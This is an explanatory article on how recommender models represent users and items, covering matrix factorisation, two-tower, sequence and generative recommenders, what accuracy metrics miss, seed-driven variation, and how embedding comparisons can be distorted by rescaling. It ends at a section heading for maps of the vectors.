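# Inspecting how recommender models represent users and items, beyond predictive accuracy

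## What a recommender learns about users and items

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as films on a streaming service, products in a shop or posts in a feed. Its central component is a recommender, a model that scores items for a user and ranks them by score. *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) describes an early example, GroupLens, a 1994 news filter that looked for readers whose past ratings resembled a given user's and recommended the articles those readers had rated highly. Many later models represent each user and each item more compactly, as a list of numbers called an embedding or vector, and compute scores from these lists.

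Training sets the numbers from records of what users did, so whatever a model has learned about users and items is in those numbers and in the arithmetic that combines them.

### From a viewing table to vectors

The raw material is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In early research the cells held star ratings. Today most datasets have only a 1 where the user watched, clicked or bought something, and a blank everywhere else. A purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the thing, as Castells and Jannach note, and a blank is more ambiguous still: the user may have disliked the film or never come across it. A table small enough to work through by hand looks like this:

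| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User u | 1 | | |
| User v | | 1 | |

Matrix factorisation, which became the preferred method in the mid-2000s, predicts what belongs in the blanks. The developer picks a number of dimensions, and the model gives every user and every item a vector with that many numbers. The score of an item for a user is the dot product of their two vectors: multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. With two dimensions, suppose the vectors are

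A = (2, 1), B = (1, 2), C = (1, 0)

u = (3, 1), v = (1, 3)

User u's score for film A is then 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. The scores for B and C are 5 and 3. For user v the three scores are 5, 7 and 1. So the model ranks the films A, B, C for u and B, A, C for v, and the highest-ranked film that each has not seen is B for u and A for v. The vectors are made up, with round numbers for easy arithmetic. In trained models the coordinates seldom correspond to anything a person would name. If the first coordinate here did represent a quality such as action, A would have more of it than B, and u would like it more than v does.

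Training looks for vectors that make a certain total as small as possible. In the basic version that Castells and Jannach give, the total is

Σ (r(u,i) − p_u · q_i)² + λ(‖p‖ + ‖q‖)

Here r(u,i) is the value in the table for user u and item i, p_u is the user's vector and q_i is the item's. The first part adds up the squared gaps between table and score. If u had given film A five stars, the score of 7 would contribute (5 − 7)² = 4. The second part, the regularisation term, grows with the length of the vectors, and the developer chooses λ to set how strongly it penalises that length. Without this penalty, a model with many dimensions can fit chance variation in the table and then predict badly for cells that were not used in training. A common procedure starts from random vectors and changes them in many small steps that tend to lower the total.

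If the table contains only ones and blanks, and the sum runs only over the filled cells, the model could fit perfectly by giving everything a score of 1. Developers therefore include some or all of the blanks, with an assumed value such as 0, and usually give them less weight. They can also train on order alone. Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a widely used method of this type, converts the difference between two items' scores into a probability that one outranks the other. For u, film A outranks film B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(7−5)), or about 0.88. Training raises this probability for pairs where the user chose the first item and not the second. The scores have no natural scale, so film A's 7 is meaningful only relative to u's scores for other films.

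### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

The dot product also works between two items, but a more common measure for that purpose is cosine similarity: the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, which is √5 for A and for B and 1 for C. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the example:

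- A and B: 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.80
- A and C: 2 / (√5 × 1) ≈ 0.89
- B and C: 1 / (√5 × 1) ≈ 0.45

An item's nearest neighbours are the items whose vectors are most similar to its own by a stated measure. The same model can give an item different nearest neighbours under different measures. For example, A's nearest neighbour is C by cosine similarity but B by dot product, where B scores 4 and C scores 2. B and C tie by straight-line distance.

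The choice of measure also affects recommendations. If the model ranked films for u by cosine similarity instead of the dot product, C (0.95) would overtake B (0.71) for second place, because cosine similarity ignores how short C's vector is. Some systems, such as the retrieval model in *BACH* (2026), scale every user and item vector to length one, which makes the two measures equal. When a model does not do this, cosine similarity discards vector length, which the model uses to rank items.

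### Two-tower models

Matrix factorisation stores a vector for each user and item in its training table, so it has no vector for a film added after training. A two-tower model instead computes the vectors with two networks. The user tower takes in what the service has on a user, such as recent activity or a profile, and the item tower takes in details of an item, such as its title, description and category. Both output vectors of the same length, and the score is usually their dot product. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) treats matrix factorisation as a case of the same design, which makes sense if a tower can simply look up a stored row.

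Training often compares the item a user chose with items other users chose. The model converts the items' scores into shares that add up to one, and training raises the chosen item's share. If the candidates for user u are films A, B and C, with scores of 7, 5 and 3, A's share is e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁵ + e³), about 0.87.

The design is attractive because it is fast. The item tower takes no user data as input, so a company can compute all its item vectors in advance and store them in an index. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* that a request then takes one pass through the user tower and a search for the stored vectors that score highest against the result. They contrast this with the cross-encoder, a model that processes user and item together. A cross-encoder tends to be more accurate, but it has to run again for every pair, and it has no separate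 item vector to look up because what it computes about an item depends on the user.

A two-tower model stores item vectors in an index but computes a user's vector only when the user tower runs, so anyone who wants to examine a user vector has to feed the tower a saved history. What that vector represents depends on the tower's inputs. Airbnb's search model, described in *Applying Embedding-Based Retrieval to Airbnb Search* (2026), computes listing vectors in a daily batch, using the previous day's prices and availability. Its other tower encodes the search request, including the number of guests and the size of the area, so the resulting vector describes a query more than a person. The content recommender in *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) builds its user vector from one part for the current session and another for longer history, and an inspector could examine either part alone.

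### Sequence models

A third family predicts the next item from the order of the previous ones. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced the best-known example, SASRec. The model takes a user's most recent items, up to 200 for MovieLens-1M, a public set of a million film ratings. It looks up a vector for each item in a table and adds a second vector that marks the item's position in the sequence. It then applies self-attention layers. At each position, a layer forms a weighted average of transformed vectors from that position and all earlier ones, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. A small network then transforms each result. After two rounds, the output at the last position serves as the user vector, and its dot product with each item's vector is that item's score.

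SASRec stores nothing per user. Removing one film from the history changes the user's representation, so "the vector of user u" always means the vector for a particular history. Kang and McAuley tried adding a stored vector for each user and found no gain in accuracy. An item is represented both by its row in the embedding table, which is the same for every user, and by the activation computed at its position when the model runs, which also reflects what the user watched before. SASRec uses the same table to look up the history and to score candidates. A variant with two separate tables did worse on all four datasets tested. In that variant, each item has two stored vectors, so anyone making a claim about "the item's embedding" would have to specify which one.

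BERT4Rec (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) drops the restriction to earlier items. During training, it hides random items in a user's history and predicts them from the items on both sides. To make a recommendation, it appends a placeholder to the end of the history and predicts which item belongs there. The final activation at that placeholder is the user's representation. BERT4Rec passes this activation through one more layer before taking the dot product with the item table, then adds to each item's score a number that is the same for every user. Taking the cosine between the placeholder activation and the item vectors leaves out both steps.

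### What services run in 2026

Large services usually use several models in sequence. A fast retrieval stage picks candidates from the whole catalogue, and slower stages rank them. Xu and colleagues at Meta call two-tower models "the cornerstone of industrial retrieval". Meanwhile, sequence models like SASRec have grown much larger and are now used in the ranking stage.

Generative recommenders, a newer development, output the item they recommend as a short code, or semantic ID. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method. A text encoder turns an item's description into a vector. An algorithm finds the closest vector in a learned list of 256, and that vector's position in the list becomes the first number in the code. The algorithm subtracts this vector from the original, finds the closest vector to the remainder in a second list,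 and repeats the process with a third. A fourth number separates items that would otherwise share a code. Similar items should get overlapping codes, so that (10, 21, 35) is closer to (10, 21, 40) than to (10, 23, 32). A sequence model then takes in the codes of a user's past items and produces the code of the next one, number by number.

YouTube retrieves videos this way in production, using a language model described in *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025). *TGR* (TGR Team, 2026) reports that its models serve hundreds of millions of users at Tencent. One generative model there supplies candidates alongside other retrieval methods, while the new ranking model still outputs a score for each item. Codes are also used outside generative models. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists ranking systems at Google, Kuaishou and Meta that use them as inputs.

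Researchers disagree about whether generative retrieval will replace two-tower models. Xu and colleagues object to its serving cost and to generated codes that match no real item. A paper by He and colleagues reports that fewer than 5% of codes have this problem after final training, and that retrieval is better than with a heavily tuned production model that uses large embedding tables. Both designs are in use, so an inspector has to be prepared to examine either.

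Generative models have more parts to inspect. The item codes can be partly interpreted. On a dataset of Amazon beauty products, Rajput and colleagues found that the first number in the code tracked the broad product category. But their codes are built from item descriptions, without user behaviour, so they show what the text encoder captured. What the recommender learned from behaviour is in its vectors for each code number and in its activations. This separation is less clear at YouTube, where the codes are also trained to represent videos that people tend to watch together as similar.

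### Hit rate and NDCG

Developers compare all these models by offline accuracy. They hold some recorded interactions out of training, often each user's last one, and check how high the model ranks the items in them, mostly using two measures.

Hit rate at N (Hit@N) is the share of users whose held-out item appears among the top N. Suppose u later watched B and v later watched C, and the rankings exclude films each user had already seen. The ranking for u is B (5), C (3), with the held-out film first. The ranking for v is A (5), C (1), with the held-out film second. Hit@1 is therefore one user out of two, or 0.5, and Hit@2 is 1.

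Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also takes into account where relevant items appear in the list. It adds up a credit for each relevant item, smaller further down the list, and divides the sum by the largest possible total. With one held-out item per user, each user's score is 1/log₂(rank + 1) if the item is in the top N and 0 otherwise. User u scores 1 and user v scores 1/log₂ 3 ≈ 0.63, so NDCG@2 is their average, about 0.82.

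Kang and McAuley report a Hit@10 of 0.82 and an NDCG@10 of 0.59 for SASRec on MovieLens-1M. The model ranked the true next film against 100 others drawn at random, which is easier than ranking the full catalogue.

### Parameters and settings

A parameter is a number that the model learns during training. The running example has ten parameters, two coordinates for each of three films and two users. SASRec with 50 dimensions has 170,800 parameters in its item table alone for the 3,416 films in MovieLens-1M. Also storing a vector for each of the 6,040 users, as matrix factorisation does, would add 302,000.

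A setting, or hyperparameter, is a value the developer chooses before training, such as the number of dimensions, the λ of the regularisation term, the number of attention layers, the length of history the model takes in, or how long to train. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on another held-out portion of the data.

Settings can matter as much as model design. After BERT4Rec came out, some researchers confirmed that it beat SASRec and others found the reverse. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) reviewed the published comparisons and tested the available implementations. With their default settings, these implementations failed to reproduce the original results. BERT4Rec reached its originally reported accuracy only after sufficiently long training. A reader of the earlier papers could easily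 have mistaken an effect of training time for an effect of the architecture.

### Validation and open-ended inspection

Validation asks whether a model passes a fixed test. Is its Hit@10 higher than that of the model now in service? The question and the measure are settled beforehand, and the answer is yes or no. (Practitioners also use the word for the portion of data on which they choose settings, which is one instance of the same thing.)

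Open-ended inspection means examining a model to describe what it has learned, without fixing a success criterion or a single question in advance. Kang and McAuley did some of this alongside validation. Their first research question, whether SASRec outperformed earlier models, was validation. Their fourth was whether the model had learned meaningful attention patterns, which they examined by averaging the attention weights over all training sequences. The model used items from much further back on datasets with long, dense histories, and relied more on the most recent items on sparse ones. No value of the weights would have counted as a failure, but the inspection was only partly open because the question already specified which part of the model to examine.

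Arviv and colleagues broke down the vectors of two film recommenders into components without deciding beforehand what these should represent. They then worked out what the films that activated each component most strongly had in common. Some components matched genres. Others matched a film's popularity or its era, such as the 1990s or the decades before 1970, although the recommenders had trained only on viewing records, without genres or release dates.

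The practical reason to inspect a recommender's vectors is that someone may have to account for what they contain. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a paper from Amazon, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that it is hard to audit what an embedding contains about a user, or to identify why a particular person received a particular recommendation. Hit rate and NDCG help with neither, because they depend only on where the held-out items rank.

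## What an accuracy score leaves unanswered

A hit rate of 0.60 does not show how the held-out items got into the records, which users make up the 60%, whether those users were happy with what they chose, or whether a second training run would give them the same recommendations.

### Logs record what a service showed

A held-out item is something the user found in the past, often because an earlier recommender displayed it. In the running example, the held-out film for user u is B. If the service never showed u film C, a model that ranks C first scores a miss, even if u would have preferred C. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, regard this as the core problem with testing on historical data. Such tests reward a model for reproducing users' past behavior on a service, but not for finding them something better.

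Off-policy evaluation is a partial remedy. In its common form, a click on an item that the old system showed to one user in ten counts ten times as much as a click on an item it showed to everyone. But if the old system never showed an item to a user, there is no click to reweight, and Said and colleagues consider this case the most important.

The layout of an online course largely determines what a learner does next, so a recommender could get a respectable accuracy score by learning the order of the course and almost nothing about the learner. *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (2026) compares personalised recommenders with predictors that use only the structure of the platform. In one dataset, 63% of steps stayed within the same group of activities. On those steps, the best structural predictor scored an NDCG@10 of 0.132, compared with 0.107 for the best personalised model. On the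 remaining steps, the structural predictor was still slightly ahead, at 0.033 compared with 0.030.

### Averages over users

Suppose a service has 100 users, 90 with mainstream tastes and 10 with niche ones, and a developer tests two models on them:

| | Hits among 90 mainstream users | Hits among 10 niche users | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Model Y | 53 | 7 | 0.60 |

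The hit rate for mainstream users is 0.67 with X and 0.59 with Y, while for niche users it is 0 with X and 0.70 with Y. If Y replaces X, seven niche users gain a hit and at least seven mainstream users lose one. The result therefore changes for at least 14 people, although the models look interchangeable in the last column. Y has presumably learned something about niche tastes that X has not.

The developer could instead average the two groups' rates, which gives 0.33 for X and 0.64 for Y. This counts each niche user nine times as heavily as each mainstream user, and no calculation can determine whether the service should do that. Said and colleagues favour disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for different types of users and items. That works here because the niche users are labelled, which they wouldn't be in a real log. Also, with only ten niche users, a single hit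 moves the group's rate by 0.10.

### Past choices and satisfaction

People click on things they later regret, and repeat choices because they can't think of better ones. In the seminar report *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems* (Bauer, Said and Zangerle, 2024), Martijn Willemsen notes that many systems optimise for the short-term preferences visible in click data. Users may also have longer-term aims, such as living more healthily or broadening their taste in music. Old preferences can also lapse, as *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) points out, and a list that matches them closely may be boring.

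In *What Are We Optimizing For?*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) investigated what accuracy scores leave unanswered by asking users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a university. They picked four deep-learning models from a leaderboard of accuracy on MovieLens-1M: the sequence models BERT4Rec and SSE-PT; NCF, which replaces the dot product with a neural network; and GLocal-K, which compresses the rating table. They compared these with two older methods, a form of matrix factorisation (SVD) and a search for users with similar ratings.

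They began with three offline scores for each model's top eight films, using MovieLens-1M:

- Novelty is higher for films that fewer people have rated. Before scaling, a film that half of all users have rated counts 1, and a film that one user in 1,000 has rated counts about 10.
- Diversity is the average distance between pairs of films in the list, measured with descriptive tags.
- Serendipity is the average distance from each recommended film to the most similar film among the user's last 100 ratings.

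Only BERT4Rec consistently beat SVD on novelty. Most of the deep models beat SVD on diversity, with BERT4Rec ranking first, but none matched SVD on serendipity.

For the survey, the researchers retrained all six models on 983,376 more recent ratings. Each participant rated four lists of twelve films, three from deep models and one from an older method, on scales from 1 to 5. Of 3,172 people who received the survey, 445 replied. Their average ratings were:

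| Model | Diversity | Serendipity | Match with interests | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 3.96 | 2.61 | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| NCF | 3.66 | 2.50 | 3.21 | 3.46 |
| Similar users | 4.00 | 2.57 | 3.01 | 3.16 |
| GLocal-K | 3.43 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 3.14 |
| SSE-PT | 3.97 | 3.25 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| BERT4Rec | 3.66 | 2.67 | 2.81 | 3.12 |

BERT4Rec had the highest diversity offline, but participants found its lists less varied than SVD's. SSE-PT scored lower than SVD on serendipity offline but ranked first with participants. The two stages used different data, which may explain part of the mismatch.

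Sun and colleagues conclude that the deep models mostly did worse than the classic methods on user satisfaction, but their table supports a narrower claim. SVD, a classic method, and NCF, a deep model, did best, with no significant difference between them, while the similar-users method was about level with the other three deep models. The researchers kept the settings published for the older dataset, which may have put the deep models at a disadvantage, and they surveyed only active users. They also give no accuracy scores for the retrained models, so readers cannot tell whether the less satisfying ones were also less accurate on the new data. The results do show that a high leaderboard rank did not carry over to user satisfaction.

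The survey also asked what people wanted from a recommender, and 294 answered in their own words. Fifty-two mentioned only accuracy. Another 54 wanted accuracy and novelty, and 27 asked for transparency, often meaning an explanation of why a film was on the list.

Developers and users may mean different things by accuracy. *Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 users and 10 practitioners of a Chinese platform for local services such as restaurants and travel. The practitioners measured accuracy offline with AUC, the probability that the model ranks an item the user liked above one the user did not. Users judged it by how long it took to find something good, how often they ended up buying, or how much of the list didn't interest them. Some distrusted the top positions and skipped them. An average over ranks counts every miss the same, but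 one user said that most bad suggestions were easy to ignore, while a certain food made her feel sick and put her off eating altogether.

The two groups also differed over variety. Practitioners distinguished diversity within a list from novelty relative to a user's past, and admitted they had no good measure of novelty. Users treated both as "something different", and some cared about variety more than accuracy. One engineer described a rule that put at least three categories in the top ten, while several users complained that their lists covered many categories and looked messy. Thirty interviews about one platform cannot establish how common these views are, but they do reveal several kinds of bad recommendation that AUC does not distinguish.

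### Equal scores, different models

Even two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models that score equally but behave differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that predict held-out data about equally well. The model a developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the seed, the number that fixes the random steps in a training run.

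Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example:

β = 0.8, D = 2: 0.8 − 1/2 = 0.3

β = 0.4, D = 10: 0.4 − 1/10 = 0.3

Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but under the model's equations, about 8% of the population would be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 40% with the second.

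Neural networks have far more unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images. In every application they studied, from images to health records, the seed or a similarly arbitrary choice affected the results of stress tests, which check a model's behaviour on specially chosen or altered inputs. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that had similar accuracy on British participants. That accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well the predictors worked for non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135).

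Statisticians had noticed the general phenomenon much earlier. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites work from as early as 1989 on equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. D'Amour and colleagues add a distinction between underspecification and faults that the data impose on every model. As an example of a fault imposed by the data, they mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Logs skewed towards what a service displayed are another such fault, which retraining with a different seed will not remove. An underspecified property, however, can change from run to run, so an inspector who finds it in one model cannot assume that the next model has it too.

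None of these examples is a recommender, but recommenders can have the same problem. Once a model ranks the held-out film first among 5,000, the order of the other 4,999 has no effect on its score. Training similarly pushes the true next item towards the top without directly determining the order of the rest, as *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) explains.

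Researchers trained four sequence models, deleted one randomly chosen interaction from the training data, and retrained the models with the same seed. The share of test cases with the true item in the top ten changed by at most 0.003. Yet the deletion altered the recommendation lists of all users, including those with no connection to the deleted record. The researchers compared the old and new lists using rank-biased overlap, which gives the top positions the most weight. It equals 1 for identical orderings and about 0.5 for random ones, and most of the results were between 0.75 and 0.95.

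Oh and colleagues call these changes drastic, which seems too strong for the upper end of that range. Their targeted deletions had a larger effect. On records of visits to places, the most stable model had an overlap of 0.93 after a random deletion, but 0.67 after they deleted an early interaction chosen to influence as many later training steps as possible. The top-ten lists changed most for users whom the model already served badly.

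A new seed can change the top of a list even more. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) reports on models that rank molecules for a given protein, a task much like ranking films for a given user. On a catalogue of 468 molecules, two models that differed only in their seed had similar test performance but shared an average of 2.2 of their top ten molecules. Two random lists would share about 0.2. A laboratory that tested the top ten from each model would mostly be testing different molecules. Models that recommend films or products may be more consistent.

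Sometimes the accuracy score itself depends on the random seed. *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023) reports that one model's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the true item's rank) ranged from 0.159 to 0.250 when only the seed changed. According to Said and colleagues, most studies report a single run, so a small lead in a published comparison may be luck.

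Variation between models is not always a defect. A service's recommendations should change when its users' tastes do, and *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes measuring both how well a retrained model retains old patterns and how quickly it picks up new ones. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the wider literature, also says that disagreement between equally accurate models is not inherently bad. But it adds that explanations of such models often conflict about which inputs mattered, so a description of what one model has learned may be wrong for another with the same score.

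### Diversity, coverage and behavioural tests

Developers can fill some of these gaps with more metrics. Diversity and novelty measure aspects of a list that hit rate does not. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's recommendations. If a service has 5,000 films and a model recommends only 50 of them across all users, its coverage is 1%, a sign that users are getting much the same films. Few researchers use such a wide range of metrics. Said and colleagues cite a review of evaluation-focused research in which 32% of papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer.

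Behavioural tests check whether a model does something specific that its developer expects. In *Beyond NDCG* (2022), Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues describe their software package RecList, which runs such tests on any model that returns recommendations, without access to its parameters. Some tests check a rule, such as that a cable is a sensible suggestion for someone buying a television, but a television is a poor suggestion for someone buying a cable. Others measure how bad a miss was. If the held-out film is *When Harry Met Sally*, *You've Got Mail* and *Terminator* both count as misses for hit rate, though the first is a much more reasonable suggestion. A third type computes accuracy on a slice of the data, such as one brand or the least popular products.

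Chia and colleagues tried the package on shopping-basket recommendations for a sportswear retailer. Two models had almost the same hit rate, 0.197 for one that learned product vectors from browsing sessions and 0.199 for a Google service. The first did 40% better on rare products, while Google's did 200% better on the most viewed ones, so the pair resembled models X and Y. The tests also showed that the first model was particularly good on Asics products and slightly worse on Nike, a difference not visible in the overall hit rates. That model's mistakes tended to be products from the same category as the one in the basket, which are less useful when the aim is to suggest something that goes with it.

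The tests found these differences because someone had decided to look at popularity, brand and category. Calibration also depends on which features someone chooses. It measures whether a list matches the mix of a person's past choices, so a calibrated list for someone who watched 70 romances and 30 action films is roughly 70% romance. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach list choosing the item features of interest as a necessary step, and in film research the choice is usually genre. If a model instead distinguishes films people watch with their children from films they watch alone, and the catalogue has no label for that, neither a genre score nor results broken down by genre will isolate the distinction. Fixed tests of the item vectors also depend on a prior choice of what to test. A developer cannot test every combination of attributes, since twenty yes-or-no attributes already define more than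 a million.

### Why developers look inside

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies about how they try to understand their models. The participants' work ranged from credit scoring to oil pumps, and only a few worked on recommendation or ad ranking. The researchers recruited through acquaintances and looked for people with experience of the subject, so the interviews are better evidence of why people inspect models than of how many do.

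One participant, a data scientist at a social media company, described a model whose purpose was inspection. It predicted whether users would return to the service based on which features they had used. The company wanted the model to be reasonably accurate, but was more interested in "what the internals of the model tell us" about the factors associated with returning. A small gain in accuracy would have been of little use to this team if it made those factors harder to identify. The factors are only correlated with returning, so even if people who use group chats tend to come back, promoting group chats will not necessarily bring others back. Another participant had built a model of surgeons' performance to find out what drives performance rather than to forecast it.

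Others inspected models because they did not trust summary statistics alone. A doctor who worked on a model of patient mortality looked for catastrophic individual errors, which a high average can hide. A consultant found that a model's most important inputs were usually banal, and that the surprises began around the fifth or sixth. Many participants said they constantly compared models with different settings, data or inputs, but Hong and colleagues found no established method or common set of tools for these comparisons.

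Inspection tools can also be as unstable as the models they are meant to explain. One participant had used LIME, which estimates how much each input contributed to a single prediction, and got very different results depending on the random seed.

There is a reasonable case for inspecting models less. Much of the inspection that participants described began when a deployed model went wrong and someone had to find out why. That can take days, and the cause may be elsewhere, such as in the data pipeline. A team with limited time may sensibly skip inspection while a model's scores are good. If the team already knows which behaviour it needs, testing for that behaviour is quicker than exploring the model's vectors in the hope of finding it.

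Inspection does not replace a live experiment, in which a service gives different models to different groups of users and compares what the groups do. The platform that Chen and colleagues studied used offline scores only to choose which models to test in such an experiment, then used clicks and purchases to choose which to release. Live results are limited too. Bart Goethals warns in Bauer and colleagues' report that click-through rates often reflect only short-term behaviour, and that a recommendation box may be too small a part of a website for its effect to be measurable. An experiment may also show that people bought more with model Y without showing what Y had learned. But if an inspector finds that Y places silent films close together and X does not, only an experiment with users can show whether anyone watches more of them as a result.

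## Looking at the vectors of one trained model

Which items lie close together, usually the first thing an inspector looks at in a trained model, can differ between sets of vectors that produce exactly the same scores. Many such sets exist, because training fits the scores, and these depend on user and item vectors jointly.

### Rotation and rescaling

The film vectors in the running example are A = (2, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (1, 0), and the user vectors are u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 3). A quarter turn of all five, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x), gives

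A = (−1, 2), B = (−2, 1), C = (0, 1)

u = (−1, 3), v = (−3, 1)

User u's score for film A is now (−1)×(−1) + 3×2 = 7, as before, and the other five scores are also unchanged. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so every dot product, cosine and distance stays the same, but the individual coordinates change. If the films with a high first coordinate had all been action films, that pattern would now be in the second coordinate, and an eighth of a turn would have split it between the two. A single coordinate of such a model has no fixed meaning, so reading down a column of numbers to find "the action dimension" is usually a waste of time.

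Rescaling does more damage. Multiply the item coordinates by (1/2, 2) and the user coordinates by (2, 1/2):

A = (1, 2), B = (0.5, 4), C = (0.5, 0)

u = (6, 0.5), v = (2, 1.5)

Again all six scores stay the same. For example, u's score for B is 6×0.5 + 0.5×4 = 5. But the cosine similarities change:

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.800 | 0.943 |
| A and C | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| B and C | 0.447 | 0.124 |
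| u and v | 0.600 | 0.847 |

Film A's nearest neighbour changes from C to B, although both versions recommend the same films to everyone and have the same accuracy. Dot products between films are no more reliable, because A's dot product with B rises from 4 to 8.5 while its dot product with C falls from 2 to 0.5.

Any invertible linear transformation of one set of vectors leaves the dot products unchanged if the other set undergoes the matching inverse, as *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) points out for word vectors. Rotation and rescaling are special cases, as is adding part of one coordinate to another.

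### Penalties that fix the scale

Whether training permits rescaling depends on the regularisation term. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for a form of matrix factorisation in which a user's vector is the sum of learned vectors for the items the user has consumed. The paper compares two ways of penalising large values.

Separate penalties on the user and item vectors add up their squared coordinates. In the running example, that sum is 31 before rescaling and 64 after, so the two versions are no longer equally good, and training settles on one scale for each dimension. The vectors can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change their cosine similarities, so each similarity has a single value for given data and settings.

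A joint penalty applies to the product of the user-side and item-side matrices. Stretching one matrix and shrinking the other to match leaves the product unchanged, so every such rescaling has the same penalty and the cosine similarities depend on an arbitrary choice of scaling. A developer could easily end up using a joint penalty, because in linear models it is equivalent to dropout, the random deletion of inputs during training, and Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which it predicted held-out data better than separate penalties did.

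If a model with the joint penalty has as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Each item is then similar only to itself, even though the model's predictions have not changed.

The researchers also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, and trained models with 50 dimensions. They plotted the similarities between items for three moderate rescalings under the joint penalty, and for the single solution under separate penalties. The four plots look very different, although three of them come from models with identical predictions. The researchers did not score how well each plot recovers the five groups, or settle whether the solution under separate penalties, though unique, is the most meaningful one.

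*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a direct reply, accepts the mathematics but blames training with dot products and then measuring with cosines. If training keeps every item vector at length one, the rescaling is ruled out because it would change the length of some vectors. The proof overlooks special cases, such as a catalogue whose vectors differ only in the signs of their coordinates, but a large and varied catalogue is unlikely to be one of them. For vectors of length one, cosine and straight-line distance also rank neighbours identically, because the squared distance is 2 × (1 − cosine).

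Scaling the vectors to length one after training does not help, because the rescaled A and B still have a cosine of 0.943. Steck and colleagues had already suggested training with cosine similarity, and the two papers conflict less than one would expect from their titles.

These results give a fairly short list of safe comparisons:

| Comparison | After rotation | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate of a vector | Changes | Changes |
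| Cosine, dot product or distance between two items | Same | Changes |
| Cosine between a user and an item | Same | Changes |
| Dot product between a user and an item | Same | Same |
| Two items' scores across the same users | Same | Same |

The cosine between two item vectors is arbitrary unless something in the training, such as separate penalties or a fixed vector length, rules out rescaling. An inspector has to check the training code for this. Even a cosine that is not arbitrary may not measure similarity as people understand it. The proofs for penalties cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where layers often have different regularisation, but they did not test any.

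If rescaling is possible, an inspector can compare items by their scores instead. Steck and colleagues propose this for users, and the same method works for items. Film A's scores from u and v are (7, 5), B's are (5, 7) and C's are (3, 1). The cosine between score lists is 0.956 for A and C and 0.946 for A and B, whichever version of the vectors produced the scores. If there are millions of users, a random sample is enough.

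### Listing neighbours and grouping items

The inspector next chooses items, preferably by a rule fixed before anyone sees the results. For example, the inspector could sort the catalogue by number of interactions, cut it into five bands, draw ten items at random from each, and report all fifty.

Published examples tend to cover only a few famous items. *Interact2Vec* (Pires and Almeida, 2025) illustrates the model of the same name with four well-known artists and four well-known films. For the American horror film *Friday the 13th*, the three nearest neighbours were all Indian productions, but four films are too few to tell whether such a result is unusual for the model.

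For each chosen item, the inspector lists the nearest neighbours, perhaps ten, with the similarity measure and its values. Without the values, a reader can't tell whether the top neighbour has a cosine of 0.95 or 0.30. The typical cosine between two random items is also useful, because if it is 0.60, a neighbour at 0.65 is barely more similar than a random item.

Popular and rare items need separate lists. Training adjusts a film's vector mainly through the interactions that involve it, so the neighbours of a film with three viewings may depend more on its random starting point than on who watched it. Popularity can also affect the vectors directly, in ways that depend on the settings.

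The inspector can also use the full vectors to sort the whole catalogue into groups. A common method, k-means, searches for a chosen number of groups in which each item's vector is close to the group average. It will produce that number of groups from any data, even random numbers, so the inspector needs to check how well separated they are.

One such check is the silhouette score. For each item, a is the average distance to the other members of its group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. An item with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6, and an item midway between groups scores 0. A low average score is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that there are no groups. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) notes that data with poor silhouette values can still have structure among near neighbours.

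### Maps of the vectors

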